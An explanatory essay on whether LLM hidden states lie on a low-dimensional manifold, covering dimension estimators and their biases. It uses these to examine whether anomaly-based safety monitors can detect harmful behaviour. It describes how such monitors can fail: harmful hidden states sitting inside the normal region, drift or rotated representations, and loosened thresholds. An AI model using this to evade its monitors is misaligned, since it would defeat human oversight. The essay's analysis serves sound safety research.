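# Do the hidden states of language models lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and can safety monitors rely on it?

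## Hidden states and the case for monitoring their geometry

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it runs, it stores intermediate results in long lists of numbers called hidden states, which anyone who operates the model can record. Each list has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think the points from ordinary text fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of that space, which they often describe as a manifold. Some proposals for keeping language models safe depend on this picture. If normal hidden states stay within a small region, a program could learn where that region lies and raise an alarm whenever a hidden state falls outside it. Even if this picture is accurate, that may not be enough to make the alarm work.

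### From text to hidden states

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The example here is Llama 3 8B, a model with about eight billion adjustable parameters that Meta released in 2024, because several of the geometric studies use it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its list has 128,000 tokens, and the model represents each token in a text with 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers. These numbers are the coordinates of the token's hidden state at that layer, and their count is the hidden state's ambient dimension. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and an ambient dimension of 16,384.

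The computation starts by looking up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, the token's embedding. Every layer then changes that vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then works on each position separately, a division of labour that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out in formulas. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes a correction of the same length and adds it on, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

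$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. After layer 20, then, the vector is the original embedding plus forty corrections. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. When the last layer has finished, the model rescales the final vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting 128,000 scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the new position.

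From here on, a hidden state means the residual-stream vector for one token position after one layer. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. Llama 3 8B produces 32,000 hidden states for a 1,000-token prompt, or about 131 million numbers, so every study and every monitor has to choose which layers and positions to keep.

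Individual coordinates mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. (Their account sets aside the rescaling step that most models apply before each sublayer.) The rotation changes all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state but preserves the distances between hidden states. This is a good reason to study the shape that many hidden states form together rather than the value of any one coordinate.

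### A curved wire in a room

Locating a point in a room takes three coordinates, such as its distances from two walls and its height above the floor. If the point lies on a curved wire hanging in the room, one number is enough, the distance along the wire from one end. A bead on the wire therefore has one degree of freedom, even though the room has three dimensions. The wire is a one-dimensional manifold because any short stretch of it looks straight from close up. In general, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension when viewed closely enough around any point. A curled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional manifold.

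A wire wound like a corkscrew extends in all three dimensions of a room, but a single coordinate is enough to specify a position along it. Researchers therefore distinguish linear dimension, the number of straight directions that capture most of the variation in a set, from intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally, even if it curves.

The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data tend to lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Cheng and colleagues give the usual reason: the features of real data constrain one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and a word limits the words that can follow it. For a language model, the hypothesis implies that the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state depend only on a much smaller number of independent quantities, at least near any given state.

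### Which hidden states?

A single hidden state is a point, so only a set of hidden states can have a shape. Researchers have measured quite different sets while using much the same vocabulary.

Researchers most often take the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and collect these states across thousands of prompts. The resulting set shows how whole inputs differ from one another inside the model. Cheng and colleagues choose the last token because attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can contain information about the whole input. It is also the only position that the model decodes to predict what comes next. They sample 20-token passages from large text collections in batches of ten thousand, and each passage contributes one point per layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also uses last-token states,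 because this position is responsible for answering the question in the prompt.

One can instead collect the hidden states of all the tokens in a single prompt at a given layer. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) study these token clouds in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* and argue that last-token sets hide the structure inside a prompt. They start from a theory in which the change in a token's vector at each layer depends on that vector and on the distribution of all the prompt's tokens, so the cloud is the natural thing to measure. Their method needs prompts of at least about 500 tokens because a shape is hard to estimate from few points.

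One can also track hidden states as the model writes. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, record the hidden state of the newest token at each step of generation and treat the sequence within a layer as a path. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, defines such a path for the final layer only. Longer answers produce paths with more points, and *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) argues that one cannot interpret the geometry of generated answers without correcting for their length.

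Some papers combine these approaches. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools the states of up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 mathematics questions, so its sets reflect both differences between questions and changes in the states within each answer. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) averages each answer into a single vector, then compares these vectors across a dataset.

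A result about one of these sets does not carry over to another. Suppose a thousand threads of different lengths hang from a ceiling. Each thread is one-dimensional, but their lower ends scatter through all three dimensions of the room. Similarly, every answer a model writes could trace a simple path while the end points of those paths spread widely. Viswanathan and colleagues explain more specifically why estimates for token clouds and last-token sets differ. They say the tokens of one prompt share a subject, whereas the last tokens of unrelated prompts have little meaning in common, which raises the dimension of the last-token set. They add that scrambling the word order can move the two estimates in opposite directions.

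The relevant hidden states for a monitor are the ones it will check. A monitor that checks one hidden state per conversation needs evidence about states from many conversations, so a finding that each answer follows a low-dimensional path is of very little use. A monitor that checks every token as the answer is generated also needs evidence about how states vary with position.

### Monitors, with and without unsafe examples

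A monitor runs alongside a language model and flags cases that should be blocked or reviewed by a person. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives the aim of monitoring during generation as identifying an unsafe output as early as possible from what the model has produced so far. Some monitors use only the text. The monitors discussed here use hidden states, which can let them flag a case sooner because the hidden states of the prompt exist before the model generates a word.

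The standard design is the supervised probe, a small classifier that learns from hidden states with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". In its simplest form it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

For Llama 3 8B, that means 4,096 weights $w$ and one offset $b$. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) applies this kind of classifier at the last token of the prompt, though for a different purpose, to predict when a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to a misleading shortcut. Probes take little compute to run, but their weakness is that someone must already have collected labelled examples of the harm.

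In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on labelled examples. New jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) keep appearing, as do harmful behaviours missing from the labelled set. A classifier fitted to past attacks may generalise poorly to new ones. There may be no examples at all of a behaviour that a model shows rarely, or only under conditions its developers have not thought to test.

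The alternative is to model only normal hidden states. The designers collect a safe reference set of examples they judge normal, and the monitor learns from it where hidden states usually lie. It then gives each new hidden state an anomaly score, which is higher the less typical the state is of the reference set, and flags scores above a threshold. Setting the threshold does not require unsafe examples either. *SentryVLA* (2026), which applies this method to robot control, can set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores from successful runs. The method is attractive because safe data are abundant and a detector trained without examples of harm is not biased towards the harms someone happened to label.

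Researchers do need unsafe cases to test any of these detectors, and they mostly report two measures. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unsafe case higher than a random safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The detection rate at 5% false alarms, often written "TPR@5%FPR", is the share of unsafe cases the detector catches when its threshold flags 5% of the safe ones.

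Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose a detector scores 100 safe and 100 unsafe cases, and 10 of the safe cases score above every unsafe case while the other 90 score below them all. Its AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold that flags only five safe cases catches no unsafe ones. If instead 90 of the unsafe cases score above every safe case and the other 10 score below them all, the AUROC is still 0.9, but the detection rate at that threshold is 90%. The detection rate matters more to anyone who has to act on alarms, and even a 5% false-positive rate is lenient. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, it would produce 50,000 false alarms daily.

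### Five premises

The argument that leads from low-dimensional hidden states to a working monitor needs five assumptions.

1. Normal hidden states occupy a low-dimensional region.
2. A feasible sample of safe data is enough to estimate that region.
3. The behaviour that the monitor should catch produces hidden states outside the region.
4. Harmless but unfamiliar use produces hidden states inside the region, or else the monitor can tell them apart from harmful ones.
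5. The region stays where the designers estimated it.

Most of the geometric literature concerns premise 1. It can be true while the monitor fails on any of the other four.

Chen and colleagues take the high dimension of hidden states as the main reason to doubt that anomaly detection can work on them. If the states lie in a low-dimensional region, a sample of safe data can cover it more easily, but how much more easily depends on how low the dimension is. If each degree of freedom is divided into ten intervals, a region with three degrees of freedom has a thousand cells. A region with 20 has 10^20, and no reference set will put a point in each. An estimator therefore has to make further assumptions about the region, such as that it is smooth or that it splits into simple clusters. These assumptions can matter more than the dimension. For example, a solid ball in 4,096-dimensional space has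 the full dimension of the space, but a centre and a radius describe it completely.

Premise 3 is about unsafe behaviour, so no amount of safe data can establish it. A harmful request can share its grammar, vocabulary and subject with a legitimate one, so its hidden state could sit in the middle of the normal region. In their theoretical analysis, Chen and colleagues distinguish how accurately a detector estimates the safe geometry from whether that geometry separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. The first is a question about safe data, while the second also depends on what the unsafe inputs are.

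The difficulty behind premise 4 is that an anomaly score measures how unusual a hidden state is, and unusual use is mostly harmless. If a reference set consists of English questions about cooking and travel, a question in Welsh about tax law may score as high as an attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benign inputs can receive high scores when the safe data represent them poorly. They add that an operator may respond to the false alarms by loosening the threshold, which lets more unsafe inputs through. They do not recommend such detectors as a standalone replacement for supervised ones.

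Premise 5 can fail even if every other premise held when the designers fitted the monitor. The accumulated text of a long conversation, or further training of the model, might move hidden states away from the reference set. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe is the limiting case. Rotating the residual stream and all the matrices around it produces a model that gives the same answers as the old one to every prompt, and its normal hidden states form a region of the same shape and dimension. A monitor that learned the old region would still compare the new states with that region, even though they now lie elsewhere.

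## What dimension means and how it is estimated

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on how low the dimension of the normal region is. Researchers calculate dimension in several ways, and two of these can give results that differ by a factor of a hundred on the same set of points.

### Counting straight directions

Principal component analysis finds the straight direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variance of the points along the $i$-th direction is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. One definition of linear dimension is the smallest number of these directions that together account for at least 90% of the total variance. The 90% threshold is a convention. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) calls the same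 kind of count the embedding dimension and gives 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience.

The participation ratio does without a threshold:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ directions have equal variance and all others have none, the ratio is exactly $D$. Adding a direction with tiny variance barely changes the ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it more stable than a count of the nonzero eigenvalues.

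These two versions of linear dimension can give very different values, so two papers can report different dimensions for the same hidden states and both be correct. Suppose one direction accounts for half of the variance and 100 others share the other half equally. It takes 81 directions to reach 90% of the variance, but the participation ratio is only about 4, because squaring the eigenvalues gives the one large direction nearly all the weight.

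### Counting coordinates

Intrinsic dimension depends on how a set fills a small neighbourhood. Draw a ball around a point on a long wire and halve its radius: the ball now contains half as much wire. On a sheet it would contain a quarter as much, and inside a solid block an eighth. In general the content of a small ball grows as $r^d$, and $d$ is the dimension. The pointwise dimension makes this exact. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it as

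$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a random hidden state falls within distance $r$ of $x$. If that probability is $c\,r^d$, the numerator is $\log c + d \log r$. The constant matters less and less as $r$ shrinks, and the ratio tends to $d$. The definition applies to one point at a time, so a wire soldered to a sheet has dimension 1 in some places and 2 in others.

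Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a real example like the corkscrew wire, in recordings from brain cells that track which way a mouse is facing. The activity of the whole population lies on a ring, so a single angle specifies it. But the ring bends and twists, which makes its linear dimension much larger than one.

The gap can be as large as the space allows. Consider the curve with the 100 coordinates

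$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$$

where $t$ runs evenly from 0 to $2\pi$. One number, $t$, fixes the position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. All 100 coordinates have the same variance, however, and none correlates with any other. The participation ratio is therefore 100, and it takes 90 directions to reach 90% of the variance. With 2,048 frequencies instead of 50, the curve would spread equally over all 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 3 8B hidden state. A monitor that flags states outside the main straight directions would then have nothing to flag, whereas a monitor fitted to the curve itself could detect almost any departure from it.

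The linear dimension can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. A cigar-shaped cloud of points in ten dimensions with 95% of its variance along its length has a linear dimension of 1 at the 90% threshold, but an intrinsic dimension of 10.

### Why the bare claim is empty

Any finite set of vectors lies on some low-dimensional manifold, so saying that hidden states do is uninformative without further conditions. A smooth curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and one can be drawn through any 10,000 vectors by joining them in any order with straight segments and rounding off the corners.

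The formula for pointwise dimension gives zero for any finite set, so it does not help here. Once $r$ is smaller than the distance from $x$ to the nearest other point, the ball contains only $x$. The numerator then stops changing while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer extend this result to the set of all hidden states a language model could produce, which also has dimension zero because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many finite prompts.

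This is a weak objection to the manifold hypothesis, since a dotted line on paper is also a finite set of points but looks like a line from reading distance. It is still a good reason to state the scale at which the hypothesis is meant to hold.

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, supply the missing conditions. They set a maximum for the manifold's volume (length for a curve, area for a surface) and a minimum for its reach. The reach is the largest number $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, since the centre is equally far from every point of the circle. Sharp bends reduce the reach, and so do places where the manifold nearly touches itself. If two separate stretches of a curve pass within 0.02 of each other, the reach is at most 0.01.

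These limits exclude the join-the-dots curve. Suppose the 10,000 vectors fit inside a ball of radius 1 and are all at least 0.5 apart. A curve through all of them must be at least about 5,000 units long, so an upper limit of 100 on the length rules it out.

The user of their test chooses a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$, a minimum reach $\tau$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared distance between the data and the manifold. From a random sample, the algorithm then reports one of two conclusions:

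- a $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $CV$ and reach at least $\tau/C$ fits the distribution to within $C\varepsilon$;
- no $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $V/C$ and reach at least $C\tau$ fits it to within $\varepsilon/C$.

The constant $C$ depends only on $d$. Some distributions satisfy both statements, and for those either report is correct. The user also sets the acceptable probability of a wrong report.

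The required sample size depends on the intrinsic dimension, through a term proportional to $V/\tau^d$, but not on the ambient dimension, which is encouraging for premise 2. With a reach of 0.1, the factor $1/\tau^d$ is $10^d$, the same as the earlier count of cells for a region with $d$ degrees of freedom. The bound on computing time is worse, since it grows exponentially in $V/\tau^d$. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what has to be specified than as a procedure to run on a language model. Most researchers estimate the dimension without testing whether a manifold exists. Their estimators will return a number for any cloud of points, whether or not the points lie on a manifold.

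### From neighbour distances to a dimension

The usual estimators assume that the points near any given point are scattered evenly over a nearly flat patch of dimension $d$. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived a formula from this assumption by treating the neighbours of a point as a Poisson process, the standard model of points that fall independently at a constant rate. Schulte and Rügamer give a shorter derivation of the same result.

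Let $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_k$ be the distances from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and treat $T_k$ as known. The other $k-1$ neighbours then lie evenly inside a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $T_k$. The chance that any one of them is within distance $t$ of $x$ is the ratio of two volumes, $(t/T_k)^d$. The relative distance $u = T_j/T_k$ therefore has probability density $d\,u^{d-1}$. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of all $k-1$ relative distances is

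$$\ell(d) = (k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log u_j$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log(1/u_j)}$$

The density of points around $x$ cancels out, because packing the points more tightly shrinks all the distances by the same factor and doesn't change their ratios.

With $k = 20$, an estimate from a single point has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the true dimension. It is also too high on average, by 12.5% when $k = 10$, and Levina and Bickel note that putting $k-2$ in place of $k-1$ in the numerator removes this error. They average the estimates over all points and over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. Later users mostly average the inverses of the single-point estimates and then invert the result, as MacKay and Ghahramani suggested.

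Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the neighbourhood to the smallest possible size. Their estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. By the volume argument above, the nearest neighbour lies within a fraction $1/m$ of the distance $r_2$ with probability $(1/m)^d$, so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ satisfies

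$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$$

This means that $\log \mu$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. Averaging over $N$ points and inverting gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

Facco and colleagues themselves estimate $d$ by fitting a straight line. For each ratio $\mu$, they calculate the share $F(\mu)$ of points whose ratio is no larger than $\mu$. They then plot $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log \mu$ and fit a line through the origin, whose slope is $d$. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points can badly distort the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with every ratio included and 22.16 after trimming. For points spread evenly over a 14-dimensional cube, whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges, trimming changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91.

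Because TwoNN looks no farther than the second neighbour, curvature and changes in density have little room to distort it. The disadvantage is that the user cannot choose the scale, which depends on how densely the data happen to lie. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, removed this restriction with an estimator named Gride. It can use the ratio of the distances to any two neighbours, and the usual choice is the $k$th and the $2k$th. The larger ball contains twice as many points as the smaller one, so $(r_{2k}/r_k)^d$ should be close to 2. The full density of the ratio is

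$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where the beta function $B(k,k)$ makes the total probability equal 1. With $k = 1$, this is the TwoNN density. For larger $k$ there is no closed formula for the best $d$, so a computer searches for it, and the curvature of the likelihood at its peak provides a confidence interval, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains.

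Gride can estimate dimension at larger scales while keeping every data point by repeatedly doubling $k$, from neighbours 1 and 2 to neighbours 2 and 4 and so on. TwoNN reaches larger scales by discarding points until the remaining ones are far enough apart. However, Gride requires a stronger assumption as $k$ grows, because the density must be roughly constant out to the $2k$th neighbour. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between resistance to noise and uniform density within the neighbourhood. In practice, researchers look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate stays level. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects its scales this way.

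### What a one per cent change in distances does

Suppose someone records 10,000 last-token hidden states at one layer and finds that $\log(r_2/r_1)$ has a mean of 0.05. TwoNN then estimates the dimension as 1/0.05, or 20. A mean of 0.04 would give 25. The geometric mean of $r_2/r_1$ is 1.051 for 20 dimensions and 1.041 for 25, so by that average the second neighbour is 5.1% or 4.1% farther away than the first. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes a variant of the formula, $\log 2/\log \mu$, where $\mu$ can be the median ratio. The median is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.028 for 25.

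The same shift has little effect when the dimension is low. Lowering the mean from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the estimate from 2 to 2.04. In general, a small change in the mean moves the estimate by about $d^2$ times that change. For a set of dimension 100, the mean is only 0.01, so underestimating it by 0.005 doubles the estimate.

Violated assumptions are a bigger problem for TwoNN than chance variation. Its standard error is roughly $d/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.2 for this example, so the 95% confidence interval around 20 runs from about 19.6 to 20.4. This calculation treats the ratios as independent, although nearby points share neighbours. Denti and colleagues cite evidence that the sharing makes little difference. But the interval is valid only if the points scatter evenly over a flat patch. If curvature or uneven density makes every ratio 1% smaller, the estimate rises by five and the interval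 stays almost as narrow. Most published error bars on intrinsic dimension are of this kind, and they are a poor guide to how far the estimate is from the true dimension.

### Too few points

In a region of unit size and dimension $d$, the typical distance from one of $N$ points to its nearest neighbour is on the order of $N^{-1/d}$. For 10,000 points, that is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.63 in 20 and 0.91 in 100. Halving the distance in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as many points.

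The "small patch" around a point in a high-dimensional set is therefore large enough to include places where the set bends, thins out or ends. Where the points thin out, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than $r^d$, so the ratios are too large and the estimate is too low. Levina and Bickel found this downward bias in all three estimators they compared and attributed it mainly to sample size. Removing the points near the edges of the set did not significantly improve the estimates. They also could not recommend using simulated data of known dimension to correct the bias, because the size of the bias depends on how the points are distributed and each dataset would need a different correction.

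They did not think this mattered much in practice, on the grounds that most interesting data have a low intrinsic dimension. For hidden states that is the very thing in dispute. In simulations by Schulte and Rügamer, the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises towards the sizes common in current neural networks. (They also have a theorem which, if it applies, undermines comparisons between layers.)

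An estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true dimension, although it is commonly read as one. That reading is reasonable when the only problem is a shortage of points. But the trimmed estimate for the 20-dimensional heavy-tailed data was above 20, and noise can raise an estimate much further above the true dimension.

### Noise, scale and the choice of texts

Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to each coordinate. One number determines a point's position on the spiral, so the spiral's dimension is 1, but TwoNN estimated 2.99. The noise was as large as the gaps between neighbouring points along the curve, so at that scale the points seemed to fill three-dimensional space.

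More data can make the estimate worse. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. With subsamples of around 1,000 points, the estimate held steady at 2, the plane's true dimension. In larger subsamples, neighbouring points were closer together, so the noise had more effect on the distances between them and the estimate rose. An estimate that rises with sample size may therefore be recovering from a shortage of points, or it may be starting to count noise. A level stretch before the rise suggests noise, but without one it is hard to tell what the dimension is.

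Hidden states have no measurement noise apart from rounding, since the same prompt gives the same vector, but they can still vary slightly in many directions. Facco and colleagues discuss a similar case, a large molecule with $N$ atoms. Its configurations strictly have $3N$ dimensions, but neighbouring atoms block most movements, and a chemist wants to count only the few "soft" directions in which the molecule moves freely. For a monitor, the relevant scale is the distance at which it has to separate safe hidden states from unsafe ones. If a harmful request shifts the hidden state only slightly, in a direction that a coarse estimate treats as noise, a low dimension at the coarse scale does not help detect it.

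The choice of texts also affects the estimate. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) applied Gride to the final hidden states of 10,000 passages ending in nouns and 10,000 ending in prepositions. The nouns had the higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun set contained more than 2,600 different final words and the preposition set only about 43. With 25 words from each class and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimate.

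They attribute this to passages clustering by their final word. If the estimator compares a point with its 64th and 128th neighbours, and 400 passages share its final word, all the neighbours can come from the same cluster. The estimate then describes how one word varies with its context. If only four passages share the word, nearly all the neighbours end in other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. For a set of $N$ passages and a farther neighbour of rank $k$, Osman and colleagues predict that the change begins at $N/k$ different final words, or 78 in this example, and their measurements agree at all six scales they tried. A safe reference set in which every prompt ends with the same closing marker could therefore have a quite different dimension from one in which the last words vary, even if the prompts cover the same subjects.

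### Sampling bias in the participation ratio

Small samples also distort estimates of linear dimension, including the participation ratio. If we subtract the mean from a set of $P$ hidden states and assume for simplicity that the resulting vectors all have the same length, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of vectors. The average covers all $P^2$ pairs, including the $P$ pairs of a vector with itself, which have a cosine of 1. These self-pairs add $1/P$ to the average, which lowers the ratio.

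Chun and colleagues derive the general rule for experiments that sample both inputs and neurons. If $P$ is the number of inputs, $Q$ the number of recorded neurons and $\gamma$ the true participation ratio, then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The $1/Q$ term matters in brain research, where an electrode array records a small fraction of the cells. Researchers can record every coordinate of a language model's hidden state, so only the $1/P$ term remains. If the true ratio is 200, 100 prompts give an estimate of about 67, and 10,000 prompts give about 196.

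Chun and colleagues correct for this by leaving out the self-pairs and every other term in which the same input or neuron appears twice where the formula calls for two different ones. A small error remains because the final step divides one estimate by another. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected value stayed near 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested the correction on last-token states from a Llama 3 model, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at each layer, although it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right places.

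They can also correct for noise, but only with two recordings of the same inputs in which the noise differs. A second run of a language model on the same prompt reproduces the first, so this correction cannot remove small variations that belong to the hidden states themselves. Leaving out self-pairs also does not fix the 90% count, because 483 hidden states span at most 482 directions once the mean is subtracted, however many dimensions the full set has.

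## Measured dimensions of transformer hidden states, and the dispute over them

Most published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of hidden states lie between 5 and 40, although the states have between 480 and 8,192 coordinates. These estimates are the main evidence for premise 1, the claim that normal hidden states occupy a low-dimensional region. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates do not measure intrinsic dimension, because they rise across layers where the true dimension cannot increase. Their argument holds for some image networks but is incomplete for language models.

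### A peak in the middle layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated the dimension at each layer of transformers that process proteins and images. For each of about 25,000 proteins, they averaged the vectors of all positions into one, then applied TwoNN to the averages. The protein models had 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and their estimates climbed to about 20, 25 and 32 respectively in the first third of the network. The estimates then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers and rose again towards the output. In three image models, the estimates peaked at 25, 28 and 32, then all fell to 22. The study also covered text, but Cheng and colleagues describe that part as a preliminary analysis of one model on one dataset.

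The low values for proteins roughly agree with an earlier study that compared aligned protein sequences directly, without a neural network, and found between 6 and 12 dimensions. This suggests that the estimates in those layers reflect how proteins really vary, but no comparable measurement exists for text.

Cheng and colleagues studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. All five have 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096. They drew 50,000 passages from each of three text collections and applied Gride to the last-token states at every layer. The estimated intrinsic dimensions were on the order of 10. In four of the models, the estimates began to rise at about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model also had a second peak near the last layer,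 but only OLMo's was as high as the first. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they rechecked.

The peak depends on what the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text collections before cutting them into passages, the estimates stayed low at every layer. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, so variety of vocabulary cannot explain the peak. Untrained models also lack the peak. Across published copies of Pythia from many stages of training, the estimates rose at all layers as training went on, and the peak became sharper.

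The untrained model already had low estimates, and training raised them, which does not fit the common idea that training squeezes language into a low-dimensional region. Shuffled text is abnormal, yet its hidden states had a lower estimated dimension than those of ordinary text, so a low dimension is not a sign of normal input. A monitor that looked for unusually high dimension would miss shuffled text. The estimates also do not show whether the hidden states of shuffled text lie inside or outside the region that ordinary text fills.

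The peak's role in the model's processing is less clear. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer and found that grammatical and semantic information first becomes easy to extract around the peak. Valeriani and colleagues studied protein and image models and found the most meaningful representations after the peak, where the estimated dimension reaches its minimum.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

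Later studies covered more models and more kinds of text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers the widest range, with 28 models answering multiple-choice questions and simple template tasks. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, pooled the hidden states of every token in a sample of Wikipedia passages. Anderson compared two sizes of Llama on questions about law, science, mathematics and code. The table lists their results with the earlier ones and those of Osman and colleagues, who varied the number of different final words in their passages.

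| Study | Models | Set of hidden states | Estimator | Estimated dimension | Ambient dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | 6 protein and image models, 35 million to 3 billion parameters | average over all positions, one vector per protein or image | TwoNN | peaks of 20 to 32 | 480 to 2,560 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 language models, 6.5 to 8 billion | last token of 20-token passages | Gride | of the order of 10 | 4,096 |
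| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 28 language models | last token of multiple-choice and template prompts | maximum likelihood, TwoNN, Gride | mostly 5 to 37 | 768 to 4,096 |
| Mabrok | 6 language models, 124 million to 1.5 billion | every token of Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 states per layer | TwoNN; maximum likelihood | peaks of 19.2 to 22.1; peaks of 23.1 to 29.8 | 768 to 2,048 |
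| Anderson | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | last token of the prompt, final layer only | maximum likelihood | 15 to 25 | 4,096 and 8,192 |
| Osman and colleagues | 8 language models, 410 million to 12 billion | last token of four-sentence Wikipedia passages | Gride at six scales | depends on the scale and the number of different final words | 4,096 in the main model |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it appears. Mabrok's TwoNN peaks stay close to 20 while the ambient dimension grows from 768 to 2,048. This could be because Wikipedia text varies in about 20 ways whichever model processes it, but an estimator that falls far short of the true dimension could also produce a stable figure. In Schulte and Rügamer's simulations, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimated the dimension of a 50-dimensional ball from 5,000 points, and placing the ball in a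 higher-dimensional space barely changed their estimates. Mabrok had only about 1,800 points per layer, many of them from the same passage and therefore not independent.

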